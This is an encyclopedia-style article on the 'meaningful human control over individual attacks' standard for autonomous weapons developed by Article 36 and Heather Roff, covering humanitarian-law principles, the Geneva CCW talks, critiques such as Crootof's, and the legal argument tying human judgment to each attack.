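# Meaningful Human Control over Attacks: The Standard for Autonomous Weapons Developed by Article 36 and Heather Roff

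## Autonomous weapons, the Geneva talks and the authors of the standard

Meaningful human control over individual attacks is a proposed standard for the use of autonomous weapons, which can find and strike targets without a person choosing each one. Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36 coined the phrase in 2013. He and the political scientist Heather M. Roff developed the standard in an April 2016 briefing paper. They wrote the paper for diplomats meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 but have not yet agreed on binding rules for them.

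### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, uses sensor data to select targets and apply force to them without a human choosing each target. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, say the problem lies in autonomy over the "critical functions" of identifying a target, selecting it and applying force to it. An aircraft that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon under this definition if a person still performs those functions.

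Governments use much the same test. The United States Department of Defense counts any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further human intervention, including one that a human supervises and could override, according to the definition reproduced in Kumar's *AI Researcher Heather Roff* (2016). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) words its test a little differently, but *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), treats the two as a shared understanding. In Geneva, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) uses the wording "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in its December 2025 draft, the *Rolling Text*. Under that draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of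 its targets.

Much depends here on the word "select", and Roff complained to Kumar that nobody quite knows whether it means more than "detect".

The pilot of a remotely piloted drone watches the video feed, picks out a vehicle and releases the missile. Anews points out that when the operator controls all targeting and use of force in this way, the drone is not an autonomous weapon. The two are easily confused. In *Magnifying human confusion*, a later essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff recalls that much of the early debate on autonomous weapons consisted of criticism of "drone warfare", although humans piloted those drones.

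With a homing missile, the machine does more. A pilot sees a tank, locks the missile's seeker on to it and fires, and the missile steers itself to the tank. After launch, the pilot may be unable to correct its course. But a human identified and selected that tank, at that place and time, and the missile uses its sensors only to reach it.

A weapon sent to search an area works differently. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, which a crew launches from a vehicle behind the battle zone. It circles over a wide area for hours and attacks an enemy radar when it detects the radar's emissions. The crew has chosen a kind of target, a region and a period of time, but not the specific radar, and it may not know whether there is one. Such a weapon's target profile is the pattern of sensor data it treats as a target, such as a radar signal for the Harpy or a heat shape for some other weapon. A human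 decides on the profile beforehand, and the weapon applies it to whatever it detects.

The chair of the expert group made a similar distinction in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. He contrasted a group of targets that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified, with a class of targets within which the system determines what to engage. A weapon of the second kind falls within the expert group's description of an autonomous weapon. He added that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended.

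Autonomous weapons do not need artificial intelligence; a fairly simple sensor and a fixed target profile are enough. The term refers to the whole weapon system. Roff imagines a combat aircraft that flies to a set of coordinates, assesses the threats there, chooses an air-to-air missile, fires it and flies home. The autonomous weapon in her example is the aircraft with its sensors, processors and communications, and the missile is one part of it.

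### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law restricts the weapons and methods that combatants may use in war, and it protects people who are not, or are no longer, taking part in the fighting. The ICRC explains that many of its rules on the conduct of hostilities are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Three of these rules come up constantly in the debate on autonomous weapons.

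Under the principle of distinction, attackers must tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and direct their attacks only at combatants and military objects. If an ammunition lorry and a school bus are travelling on the same road, a gunner may fire at the lorry but not at the bus.

The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Suppose the ammunition lorry has stopped beside a crowded market. It is still a military objective, but a commander who expects its explosion to kill dozens of shoppers must not strike it there, because those deaths would be excessive in relation to the advantage of destroying one lorry.

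Precautions in attack are the feasible steps that a commander must take to spare civilians under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. These include checking that the target is what it seems to be, and choosing the means and timing of the attack to limit harm to civilians. For example, if a targeted lorry will be on an empty stretch of road in an hour, and waiting has few drawbacks, the commander should wait.

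In these examples the lorry itself never changes. Its surroundings do, and with them the answer to whether anyone may attack it.

This law binds every state in the Geneva talks without a new treaty. Even Russia, which sees no convincing case for additional restrictions, told the other parties in September 2026 that humanitarian law applies in full to weapons that use artificial intelligence, according to the United Nations' transcript of the preparatory meeting for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The parties disagree about whether the existing law is enough, and they are not all bound by the same treaties. Turkey reminded the expert group that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I and that the group's conclusions could not impose that treaty's duties on it.

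### How the Geneva talks work

The CCW, which has 128 states parties, prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or have indiscriminate effects. The convention itself is mostly a framework, and the substantive rules are in its five protocols. Each protocol covers a type of weapon or a related hazard, and their subjects include mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each state decides which protocols to accept. States can also add new ones, as they did with the protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, fifteen years after the convention. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be Protocol VI.

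A new protocol usually starts with experts. From 2014 to 2016 the parties held informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons, and Roff and Moyes wrote their paper for the last of these. The Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. It can discuss, draft and recommend, but it cannot make law. The parties must first give a body a mandate to negotiate. They can do this at a Review Conference, held every five years, where they consider proposals for additional protocols. Negotiators then settle a text, the parties adopt it, and governments ratify it. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, urged the Review Conference of November 2026 to agree a one-year mandate to negotiate. Until then the expert group's mandate had been weaker. The group was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without prejudging the instrument's nature,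 which left open whether the result would be binding.

The parties take these decisions by consensus, meaning that a proposal passes if no state objects. Khaama Press, reporting on the 2026 conference in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, notes that opposition from a single participating country can prevent agreement. Around 100 countries supported binding rules at that conference, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, and the parties settled on two more years of expert work.

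A single objecting state can also change a text without blocking it, by naming the deletions it wants in return for its agreement. The expert group drafted on the principle that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so even agreed paragraphs could be reopened until the last day. Austria complained after the final session in September 2026 that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch accuses some states of using the procedure to obstruct progress. Other participants value it. The Dutch ambassador who chaired the group argued that the CCW lets states with very different technology and security interests deal with each other directly. The military powers whose weapons are at issue do take part in the talks.

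### Article 36, Richard Moyes and Heather Roff

Moyes and Thomas Nash founded Article 36 in Oslo on 21 January 2011. The organisation is based in Britain, and volunteers did all its work in the first months. It is named after Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this a weapons review. States carry out the reviews themselves, but the founders held that individuals and civil society also have an obligation to monitor weapons technologies and challenge their use.

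Article 36 is an advocacy organisation that has taken a side since early on. In October 2012 it met with six other non-governmental organisations in New York, and they agreed to set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. According to Stop Killer Robots, the others included Human Rights Watch and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which experts had formed in 2009. The campaign went public in April 2013 with a call for a ban.

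Before working on autonomous weapons, Moyes set up and managed bomb disposal projects for the Mines Advisory Group, a British charity. He then became director of policy at Landmine Action and co-chair of the Cluster Munition Coalition. According to Article 36's biography of him, he promoted the phrases "explosive weapons in populated areas" and "meaningful human control" as ways of organising diplomatic debate. He coordinated Stop Killer Robots until 2024 and sits on a panel that advises the British Ministry of Defence on the ethics of artificial intelligence.

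Roff is an academic who has spent much of her later career close to the American defence establishment. She received her doctorate in political science from the University of Colorado at Boulder in 2010 and was at the University of Denver when the grant for the joint project was announced in 2015. By April 2016 she was a senior research fellow in politics and international relations at Oxford, a research scientist at Arizona State University's Global Security Initiative, and a cybersecurity fellow at New America, a think tank in Washington. She later worked at the AI company DeepMind and, according to a Government Executive biography, at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, with fellowships at Cambridge and the Brookings Institution. The Carnegie Council lists her more recently at the Center for Naval Analyses. She also served as a special governmental expert on the project that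 produced the US Department of Defense's five AI ethics principles, which the Secretary of Defense signed in February 2020. She says she turned to other questions after 2016 but has kept following this one.

### The joint project

Roff says her collaboration with Moyes began in 2014. He already had the phrase "meaningful human control" and an outline of what it required, and she brought her own research on autonomous weapons. A year later, the project received funding from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from new technology. The institute's first round of grants for AI safety research, the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers. Futurism reported that the money came from a $10 million donation by Elon Musk. The recommended amount for Roff's project was $136,918, somewhat below the average for the round. Arizona State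 University held the grant in partnership with Article 36.

The plan was to bring together computer scientists, roboticists, ethicists, lawyers and diplomats to produce a framework for human control, along with academic publications, policy briefs and a public database. Article 36 was responsible for presenting the results to diplomats.

The main product was the joint briefing paper that Roff and Moyes prepared for the CCW meeting of experts in Geneva on 11–15 April 2016. A companion paper, Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), served as background to Moyes's presentation at the same meeting. The project also funded a database of existing weapons and their autonomous functions, hosted by Arizona State University, and a workshop in Arizona that Roff held with Article 36. In December 2016 Roff published another paper under her own name, in time for that year's Review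 Conference. According to Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016), this paper built on the joint work. Roff says that Canada's Department of National Defence supported the paper.

Roff and Moyes use control over "individual" attacks and control over "direct" attacks interchangeably. Their standard requires a human to exercise legal judgment and control over each attack at the tactical level, that of the local engagement, so that no weapon moves from one attack to the next without a human order. SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, working with the ICRC, asked what type and degree of human control specific attacks require in practice, however sophisticated the technology becomes, and the standard answers that question.

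## The two premises and the word "meaningful"

### From a British promise to a Geneva paper

The phrase began as a criticism of British policy. On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 replied on 23 April, the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Its press release was titled *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper Article 36 published with the press release, explained the gap Article 36 saw in the policy.

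In 2011, the Ministry of Defence had written a doctrine note that was hard to reconcile with the minister's promise. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The ministry wrote that it would then be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without human approval. The ministry thought this would be entirely legal if the system could properly assess the rules of humanitarian law.

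A government could hold both positions because "human control" is such an elastic term. As Article 36 pointed out, nobody envisages a weapon that operates without a human setting at least some parameters of its mission. If setting parameters is enough, every weapon is under human control and the minister's promise excludes nothing. Article 36 therefore asked the government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and listed three minimum requirements:

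- Information: the operator and the planners need to know about the target area, the reason why a particular object has come up as a target, the objectives of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon in that place.
- Action: a human operator must start the attack by a positive act.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for its outcome.

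All three concern what people know, do and answer for. The four "key elements" of 2016 added the design of the weapon, and the first of them is predictable and reliable technology.

In November 2013, Article 36 took the phrase to Geneva in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for CCW delegates. The organisation turned the demand into a question about what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks, and asked states to start answering it by explaining how they controlled the weapons they already had. In an updated memorandum in May 2014, Article 36 urged states to make such control an explicit legal requirement and wrote that it must be "meaningful not formulaic". In a briefing for British members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) explained that "meaningful" meant more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction. Article 36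 and Roff published their joint paper a year later.

The words "human control" are older than the full phrase "meaningful human control", which the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) credits to Article 36. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) finds "human control" in the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons and similar wording in a 2010 statement by experts meeting in Berlin.

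### Two premises and two hard cases

Roff and Moyes derive the requirement from two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a human who presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control. Both premises go back to Article 36's memorandum of November 2013, which illustrated them with a weapon that roams at will and kills people without reporting back, and a person who presses the button whenever a light comes on and has no other information.

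The first premise is hard to dispute because it is a claim about what people accept. Article 36 wrote that no state was likely to argue for the roaming weapon, and none of the governments in Geneva has asked to be allowed one. In its April 2013 paper, Article 36 also gave a reason to accept the premise, beyond the fact that people share it. The Ministry of Defence had described distinction and proportionality as problems that are difficult for a machine to solve. Article 36 objected to treating them as technical problems. No formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, so somebody has to make a moral judgement. The law also gets its authority from people who could break it and repeatedly choose to comply, and a machine running a program makes no such choice. This argument will persuade readers who think the judgement itself matters, but it doesn't address whether a machine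 would kill fewer civilians, which is what matters to someone who cares only about how many die.

The limits of the first premise are less clear than they seem. For example, a commander chooses an area and fires a sensor-fused weapon, an existing type of artillery shell or bomb, over it. The weapon's sensors search the area for a target profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first object that matches. Nobody has picked that particular object. According to Article 36's 2013 memorandum, it could be a tractor, a lorry or a school bus.

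But this weapon is under some human control, because the commander chose the place and the moment, and engineers chose the heat pattern. The same would be true of a later model that searched a whole province for a week, since people would still have chosen the province and written the pattern. If programming and launching count as control, the first premise, which concerns weapons "without any human control whatsoever", never applies to any weapon that a military would build.

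The second premise is more demanding because it denies that a human presence in the procedure is enough. It is hard to apply to a warship under missile attack. An officer sees a prompt on a screen, has a few seconds, and presses the button. He cannot check the computer's information about the approaching object. If "awareness" means awareness of that object, he has hardly more of it than the man with the light. But he may know a great deal that the other man does not: that the sea around the ship is empty, what the sensors respond to, and why the captain switched the system on an hour ago.

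Article 36 noted in April 2013 that the case for the lawful use of such systems relies on this second kind of knowledge. The operator understands how the sensor works and controls where, or for how long, it is active. The wording of the premise doesn't settle whether this is enough. It should presumably count for something, since the officer's understanding distinguishes him from someone who gives approval automatically.

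Together, the premises establish that some human control is necessary and that a token amount is not enough. There must therefore be a threshold between a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on and one who studies and approves every shot. Roff and Moyes call control that meets this threshold "meaningful". The premises do not fix the threshold, and Roff and Moyes leave open how far the human may be from the act in distance or time, and to what extent engineers can program human control into a machine.

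The premises also do not require a human to press a button for every shot. The second premise is that pressing a button is insufficient, and Roff has complained that this gets confused with the claim that it is necessary. In her 2024 essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she writes that nobody has ever had absolute physical control over any weapon, from slings to nuclear weapons, after its release, and that the standard never required it. She thinks it perverse to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate system merely because a person fired the mortar.

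The two premises also do not imply a ban on all autonomous weapons, because the sensor-fused shell may meet the standard if its search area is small and the commander knows what is in that area.

### Why "meaningful"

Roff and Moyes deliberately left "meaningful" undefined. They describe the word as an indicator that the concept needs further collective definition, and for much of the paper they write only "human control". Their reasons were diplomatic. Many states and campaigners already agreed in broad terms that humans must keep control, and a discussion that starts from this agreement has better prospects than one that starts from a disputed definition of autonomy. They also expected the final line to be a political choice, which two authors could not make for governments. Article 36's *Evaluating human control* calls the whole phrase a "placeholder".

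Still, Moyes preferred the word "meaningful". His April 2016 background paper lists "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" as alternatives, and in it Article 36 briefly explains why it chose "meaningful" over the first three.

"Appropriate" depends on context, whereas "meaningful" is general. A commander facing a salvo of missiles could say, without misusing the word, that almost no control is appropriate in the circumstances. "Effective" and "sufficient" depend on outcomes, so if a weapon destroys the right radar, one could call the control over it effective even if nobody understood why it fired. "Meaningful" is supposed to derive from an overarching principle and to suggest human meaning rather than something administrative, technical or bureaucratic.

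These reasons are not very strong. The quality Moyes values in the word is also a weakness, since, as UNIDIR observes, "meaningful" is inherently subjective and people attach different meanings to the same facts. Roff and Moyes also use the rejected word, "sufficient", when they sum up what meaningful control consists of. They ask for "sufficient" predictability in the technology, "sufficient" confidence in the information, "sufficient" clarity of human action and a "sufficient" framework of accountability. It is difficult to see how they could have avoided the word, since setting a threshold means specifying how much of something is enough.

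Moyes attached little importance to the choice of "meaningful". The May 2014 memorandum to delegates had already referred to "meaningful (or sufficient or appropriate)" control. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018), he said that his organisation did not get "too hung up" on the wording, so long as states discussed the human element. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its use of "judgment" instead of "control" may matter more than the difference in adjective.

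### Control over what

Without the words "over individual attacks", "meaningful human control" could mean control over a weapon, some of its functions, a decision or a military operation. UNIDIR noticed in 2014 that people were already dropping those words and interpreting the rest in different ways. Even allies differed over what humans should control. On 14 November 2013, Article 36 (2013) asked the CCW's members to concentrate on defining meaningful human control over individual attacks. At the same meeting, Human Rights Watch (2013), a partner in the same campaign, called for meaningful human control over "targeting and kill decisions".

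Requiring control over attacks rather than weapons changes what a military has to do. Suppose an army tests a loitering weapon thoroughly, trains its crews and can recall the weapon by radio. It can fairly claim to control the weapon. If the weapon then strikes six radars in six towns over two days, and nobody has considered what stands next to any of them, the army has not controlled the attacks and so fails the standard as Article 36 words it. The organisation accepted from the start that one attack may include several target objects. But in April 2013 it wrote that control ceases to be meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration of the target, the context and the likely effects.

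By 2016 some campaigners had made the phrase part of the definition of a fully autonomous weapon. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), describes fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". Under this definition, nobody can tell whether a weapon is fully autonomous until someone has decided how much human control counts as meaningful.

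The joint paper also uses "direct attacks" to mean the same thing as "individual attacks". A reader could take "direct" to exclude indirect fire, such as artillery aimed at a target out of sight, or to mean only attacks aimed deliberately at a person, but nothing in the argument supports either reading. "Individual" is the better word because it makes clear that someone has to exercise control in each case.

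### The charge of emptiness

Critics have said from early on that the phrase has no content. Amoroso and Tamburrini allude to this complaint in the title of their ESIL essay, *Filling the Empty Box*, but they try to supply that content rather than reject the phrase. Several states called the concept too vague, subjective and unclear.

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016), then at Yale, illustrates the standard's vagueness by imagining three states that all endorse it. State X takes it to require informed human approval of every action of a weapon. State Y thinks it is enough for an operator to watch the weapon and be able to veto what it does. State Z thinks the original programming supplies all the control needed. The three could sign the same declaration, and State Z could then deploy weapons that State X believes the declaration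 outlaws.

Moyes replies that critics are wrong to focus on the word "meaningful". Article 36 argues that any other adjective would be just as vague until states work out which elements of control are necessary, and that this work is the same whichever word they choose. Moyes also suspected that some of the hostility came from governments' discomfort with a formula that no government had proposed. UNIDIR adds that "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects" are accepted terms of humanitarian law even though the treaties do not define them.

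This is a good answer to anyone who only wants to replace "meaningful" with "appropriate", but it does not help with Crootof's three states, which would still disagree whatever adjective was used. The comparison with "unnecessary suffering" is also a little generous. That prohibition goes back to a declaration of 1868, so states have had a century and a half to define it through practice and argument, while meaningful human control was three years old in 2016. Detailed lists of requirements help only to a limited extent. Crootof expects that states which accept "sufficient information" and "proper training" as components of control will then argue about what "sufficient" and "proper" mean.

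### Crootof's floor

Crootof thinks the term's imprecision may be its strength, because international law depends on the consent of states, and they often find it easier to agree on a vague principle first. For example, they agreed that everyone has a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. A flexible term also suits new technology, since states can use it to prohibit extreme cases now and leave room for machines not yet invented.

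Crootof's model is the existing law on new weapons, which contains two similarly loose prohibitions. A weapon must not be indiscriminate by nature or cause superfluous injury. Both rules settle the clear cases but leave the cases in between open to dispute. When campaigners argued that anti-personnel landmines were already unlawful as inherently indiscriminate, the United States answered that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not. Crootof suggests that a rule against weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control could join these two, and that states would make it more concrete over time as they applied it in their weapons reviews.

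Crootof worries that someone will define the vague term to require something that makes war worse. Her example is a definition proposed in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which required a commander to have full awareness of the situation in the target area and a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack. If this were the minimum for all attacks, it would outlaw many ordinary weapons. Crootof quotes two analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, who observed that people have fought without perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. She also imagines a commander choosing between a precision-guided munition and a piloted bomber. The bomber may offer more human control, but the guided munition is often safer for the attacking side,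 and its accuracy lets the commander use less force, so fewer civilians are likely to die.

She therefore proposes that any definition of meaningful human control must at least be consistent with the rules of distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions. A definition is wrong if obeying it would ever oblige a commander to choose the attack that protects people less. She wants states to reject outright any reading that gives priority to control "at the cost of increased risk to soldiers and civilians".

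Crootof's test is useful for ruling out definitions that require too much human control, but it doesn't rule out those that require too little. It sets a minimum for the protection of people, which in effect limits how much human control a definition can require. State Z, with its faith in programming, passes easily if its weapons hit the right targets.

Her last step also goes further than the law she builds on. Distinction, proportionality and precautions protect civilians, but they do not require an attacker to use the method safest for its own soldiers. Obeying them can expose those soldiers to danger, as when a commander delays a strike to verify a target. A control requirement that increased the risk to some soldiers but reduced it for civilians would break none of the three rules.

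Roff and Moyes would object for a different reason. Crootof treats existing law as fixed and human control as the term that needs restraint. Roff and Moyes regard the law itself as malleable, because its key terms, above all "attack", can be reinterpreted as weapons change. If a state can call a week of strikes across a province one attack, the minimum standard set by law weakens. In their view, human control has to keep the law stable at least as much as the law has to limit what "human control" means.

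### A "political concept"

In her 2024 essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff writes that Moyes "privately" and "unabashedly" called meaningful human control a "political concept", designed to get states to a negotiating table to discuss a binding prohibition of lethal autonomous weapons. She adds that this is still Article 36's official position. She is recalling Moyes's remarks from private conversations, in an essay that accuses academics, politicians and campaigners of misunderstanding and misrepresenting the concept.

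Article 36's published account is close to Roff's. In April 2016 the organisation wrote that it had always presented the phrase as a way to structure a productive debate, not as the conclusion of one. Moyes said much the same in the podcast two years later. "Structuring a debate" sounds more neutral than Roff's version, but Article 36 was open about the outcome it wanted. In its *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems* (2014), it told delegates that it wanted a treaty with a positive obligation of meaningful human control, which would prohibit weapons that operate without it. CNAS (2015) accurately described the phrase as coined by people who wanted a ban. The joint paper that Roff signed says that the decision on where to draw the line will be political.

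So the private remark, if Moyes made it, adds little to what delegates could already read at the time. It does not affect the two premises, because a person who presses a button without understanding why lacks control, regardless of what Moyes hoped to achieve by pointing this out.

Moyes and Roff kept the term "meaningful human control" open so that governments with different views could support it. Such support is evidence that the term works as intended, but it is poor evidence that these governments have accepted a particular rule. It is even weaker evidence that they have accepted control over each individual attack, which many of them leave out when they repeat the phrase. Crootof reports that some people have nonetheless concluded, from the lack of opposition, that meaningful human control is already a rule of customary international law, which binds all states without a treaty.

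## Why control attaches to each attack

Roff and Moyes attach human control to each attack, rather than to the weapon or the mission, because they think the existing law of targeting already works that way. In their view, Additional Protocol I of 1977 requires a person to judge each attack, and nobody fulfils that duty if a machine moves from one attack to the next by itself. This argument does not depend on how well machines perform, so it would apply equally to a weapon that never hit the wrong target. Moyes sets it out most fully in his April 2016 background paper for Article 36.

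### The argument from Additional Protocol I

The argument starts from the premise that only people have duties under the law. Article 57(2)(a) places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Moyes takes these to be people. He quotes the lawyer Marco Sassòli, who told an ICRC meeting in 2014 that "only human beings are addressees of international humanitarian law". A weapon that fires at a heat pattern typical of armoured vehicles is therefore carrying out a process, not applying the rule of distinction, and the commander has to take that process into account when she judges whether the attack is lawful. The premise is fairly safe, since Roff notes in her essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that the American Law of War Manual also places the duties of distinction and proportionality on persons, not weapons.

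The next premise is that these duties apply attack by attack. Article 49(1) defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", and the main targeting rules then use the attack as their unit:

- Under Article 51(4)(a), an attack is indiscriminate, and so unlawful, if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective.
- Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".
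- Article 51(5)(b), the rule of proportionality, compares the civilian harm expected from an attack with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
- Article 57(2)(a) requires precautions "with respect to attacks", and attackers must refrain from "any attack" if they expect excessive civilian harm.

Moyes concludes that a human must make a legal determination about a specific objective, based on the circumstances at the time, and must be able to act on it. Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If a person realises this but cannot stop the weapon, their judgment has no effect, so Moyes asks for control as well as judgment.

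If this is right, a weapon may not go from one attack to another unless a human has judged each one. It also may not set its own military objective. Suppose a commander sends a weapon against a tank company in a wood. The weapon destroys the tanks and then detects an artillery battery two kilometres away. It must leave the battery alone until a person has judged an attack on it, even if the battery is obviously military.

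Inside the wood, the weapon may choose which tank to hit. Moyes distinguishes the military objective, which a human has assessed, from the "target objects" that the weapon strikes during the attack. This distinction leaves room for some autonomous weapons. But Article 52(2) of the treaty defines military objectives as objects, so each tank is an objective in its own right. Read strictly, this would require a human to judge every tank, and no autonomous weapon could comply. A more generous reading could treat "the enemy's tanks" as a single objective. Moyes concedes that the law alone does not settle what counts as a specific military objective.

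The argument is also weaker at sea and in the air than on land. Under Article 49(3), these targeting rules apply to warfare that may affect civilians or civilian objects on land. A warship that shoots down missiles far from any coast remains under the existing law of naval warfare, which the Protocol leaves in place, and Article 57(4) adds a duty to take "all reasonable precautions" against civilian losses.

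### Why the tactical level

At the strategic level, a government might decide to drive an enemy out of a region. At the operational level, a headquarters plans the campaign and might order its forces to destroy all air defences along the coast within a week. At the tactical level, a crew fires at a single radar. Roff and Moyes place the duty at the tactical level because this is the lowest level at which a human must make a legal judgment. A state cannot meet their standard by showing only that someone gave a strategic or operational order.

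In a conventional force, a general's order to destroy the coastal air defences leaves many decisions to other people. Her staff choose the radars, planners pick the weapon and the hour, and a pilot may notice a school bus beside the target. Each of them knows more than the general about a particular place and can object. If she gives the same order to a weapon that searches the coast by itself for a week, nobody makes these later decisions. She cannot make them in advance because she does not know what will be next to each radar.

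Moyes adds a legal reason. If commanders applied the law only at the strategic level, they could approve a large operation for its broad expected results even if many individual actions within it were violations in themselves.

Roff and Moyes overstate the point when they write that their standard "precludes a commander at either the operational or strategic levels" from meeting the preconditions for control over attacks. Taken literally, this means that no general could approve a single strike. Yet armed forces refer their hardest cases to senior commanders. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two lawyers at the US Naval War College, describe the American procedure in *Out of the loop*. Staff estimate the civilian casualties an attack is likely to cause, and higher estimates require approval from more senior commanders. A general who studies one building, the people in it and the bomb her pilots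 will use is making a tactical judgment, whatever her rank. Roff and Moyes's reasons concern what the commander knows about the attack, and a general can know enough about an attack on one building.

### An attack has no fixed size

Applying the standard requires knowing where one attack ends and the next begins. Roff and Moyes admit that nobody has defined this in practical terms. The treaty defines "attacks" in the plural, as "acts of violence", so a single attack could consist of one act or two hundred.

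Much of the legal dispute over the word "attack" concerns which kinds of act qualify. According to *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a guide from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, lawyers understand attacks as combat action, and an operation can qualify because of its violent effects even if its means are not violent. *The Definition of an "Attack" under the Law of Armed Conflict*, a post for the Lieber Institute at West Point, argues that the definition in Article 49 does not settle the matter, because "attack" also has a meaning in the branch of the law that protects persons and objects. Neither point helps decide whether forty missile strikes are one attack or forty.

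Until now, most attacks have stayed fairly small because crews get tired, aircraft run out of fuel, and someone has to find each target. Autonomous weapons loosen these limits because they may be able to strike objects of the same class that are far apart. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that attacks each vehicle in a group of fighting vehicles. He thinks this might be reasonable if the group is in a bounded area that the commander knows about. The more widely the vehicles are spread, the less she knows about their surroundings, and at some point, which the law does not define, she can no longer make a reasonable legal assessment.

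Roff and Moyes fear that states will gradually widen what counts as an attack. One state might describe a two-hour search of a valley as a single attack, and if nobody objects, another might say the same of a two-day search of a district. State practice influences how lawyers interpret a treaty, so the meaning of "attack" could change without anyone amending the Protocol. Eventually a whole campaign might count as one attack, and a commander could meet the duty to judge every attack by approving the campaign once. Roff and Moyes want states to adopt the requirement of human control to counter this expansion before it happens.

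Neither of the April 2016 papers gives an example of a state that has stretched the word in this way, so the fear is a prediction. It is plausible because a state that owns a long-range searching weapon has an obvious reason to prefer a broad definition, and no text prevents it from using one.

### One approval, twenty strikes

Suppose a commander wants to stop an armoured division by cutting off its fuel. She releases a group of loitering weapons over a province for three days and approves strikes on every vehicle that matches the profile of a military fuel tanker. Her staff expect about twenty strikes and about twelve civilian deaths in total. She concludes that twelve deaths would not be excessive relative to the large advantage of stopping a division.

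Eighteen of the weapons' twenty strikes hit tankers in depots and on open roads, and one civilian dies. On the second day, a weapon strikes a tanker that has stopped in a crowded market street, killing ten people. On the third day, a weapon destroys a tanker that the enemy has given to a civilian hospital to supply its generators, and the driver dies. The total is twelve deaths, the number her staff predicted.

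No officer who knew the facts could lawfully have ordered the last two strikes. The hospital's tanker no longer contributed to military action, so it was not a military objective under Article 52(2). The tanker in the market was still a military objective, but it is hard to justify ten deaths to destroy one tanker out of twenty, especially if it was about to leave.

The commander may still have done nothing wrong under existing law, because the law judges her on what she expected when she gave the order. She expected an average of 0.6 deaths per tanker, which seems modest, but the average doesn't show how much greater the danger was on the market street. A person who had to approve the strikes depot by depot and road by road could have seen the crowd and waited. That would have been slower, and some tankers might have escaped.

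The treaty limits this kind of bundling in Article 51(5)(a), which neither April 2016 paper cites. The article prohibits a bombardment that treats several "clearly separated and distinct military objectives" in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians as a single objective. This supports Roff and Moyes, because it shows that the drafters foresaw the danger of combining targets and prohibited one form of it. But the rule applies only where civilians are concentrated, and a state could argue that aiming a weapon separately at each tanker does not treat them as one objective. The rule could even count against Roff and Moyes, because if the drafters prohibited bundling there, they may have meant to allow it elsewhere.

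### "Considered as a whole"

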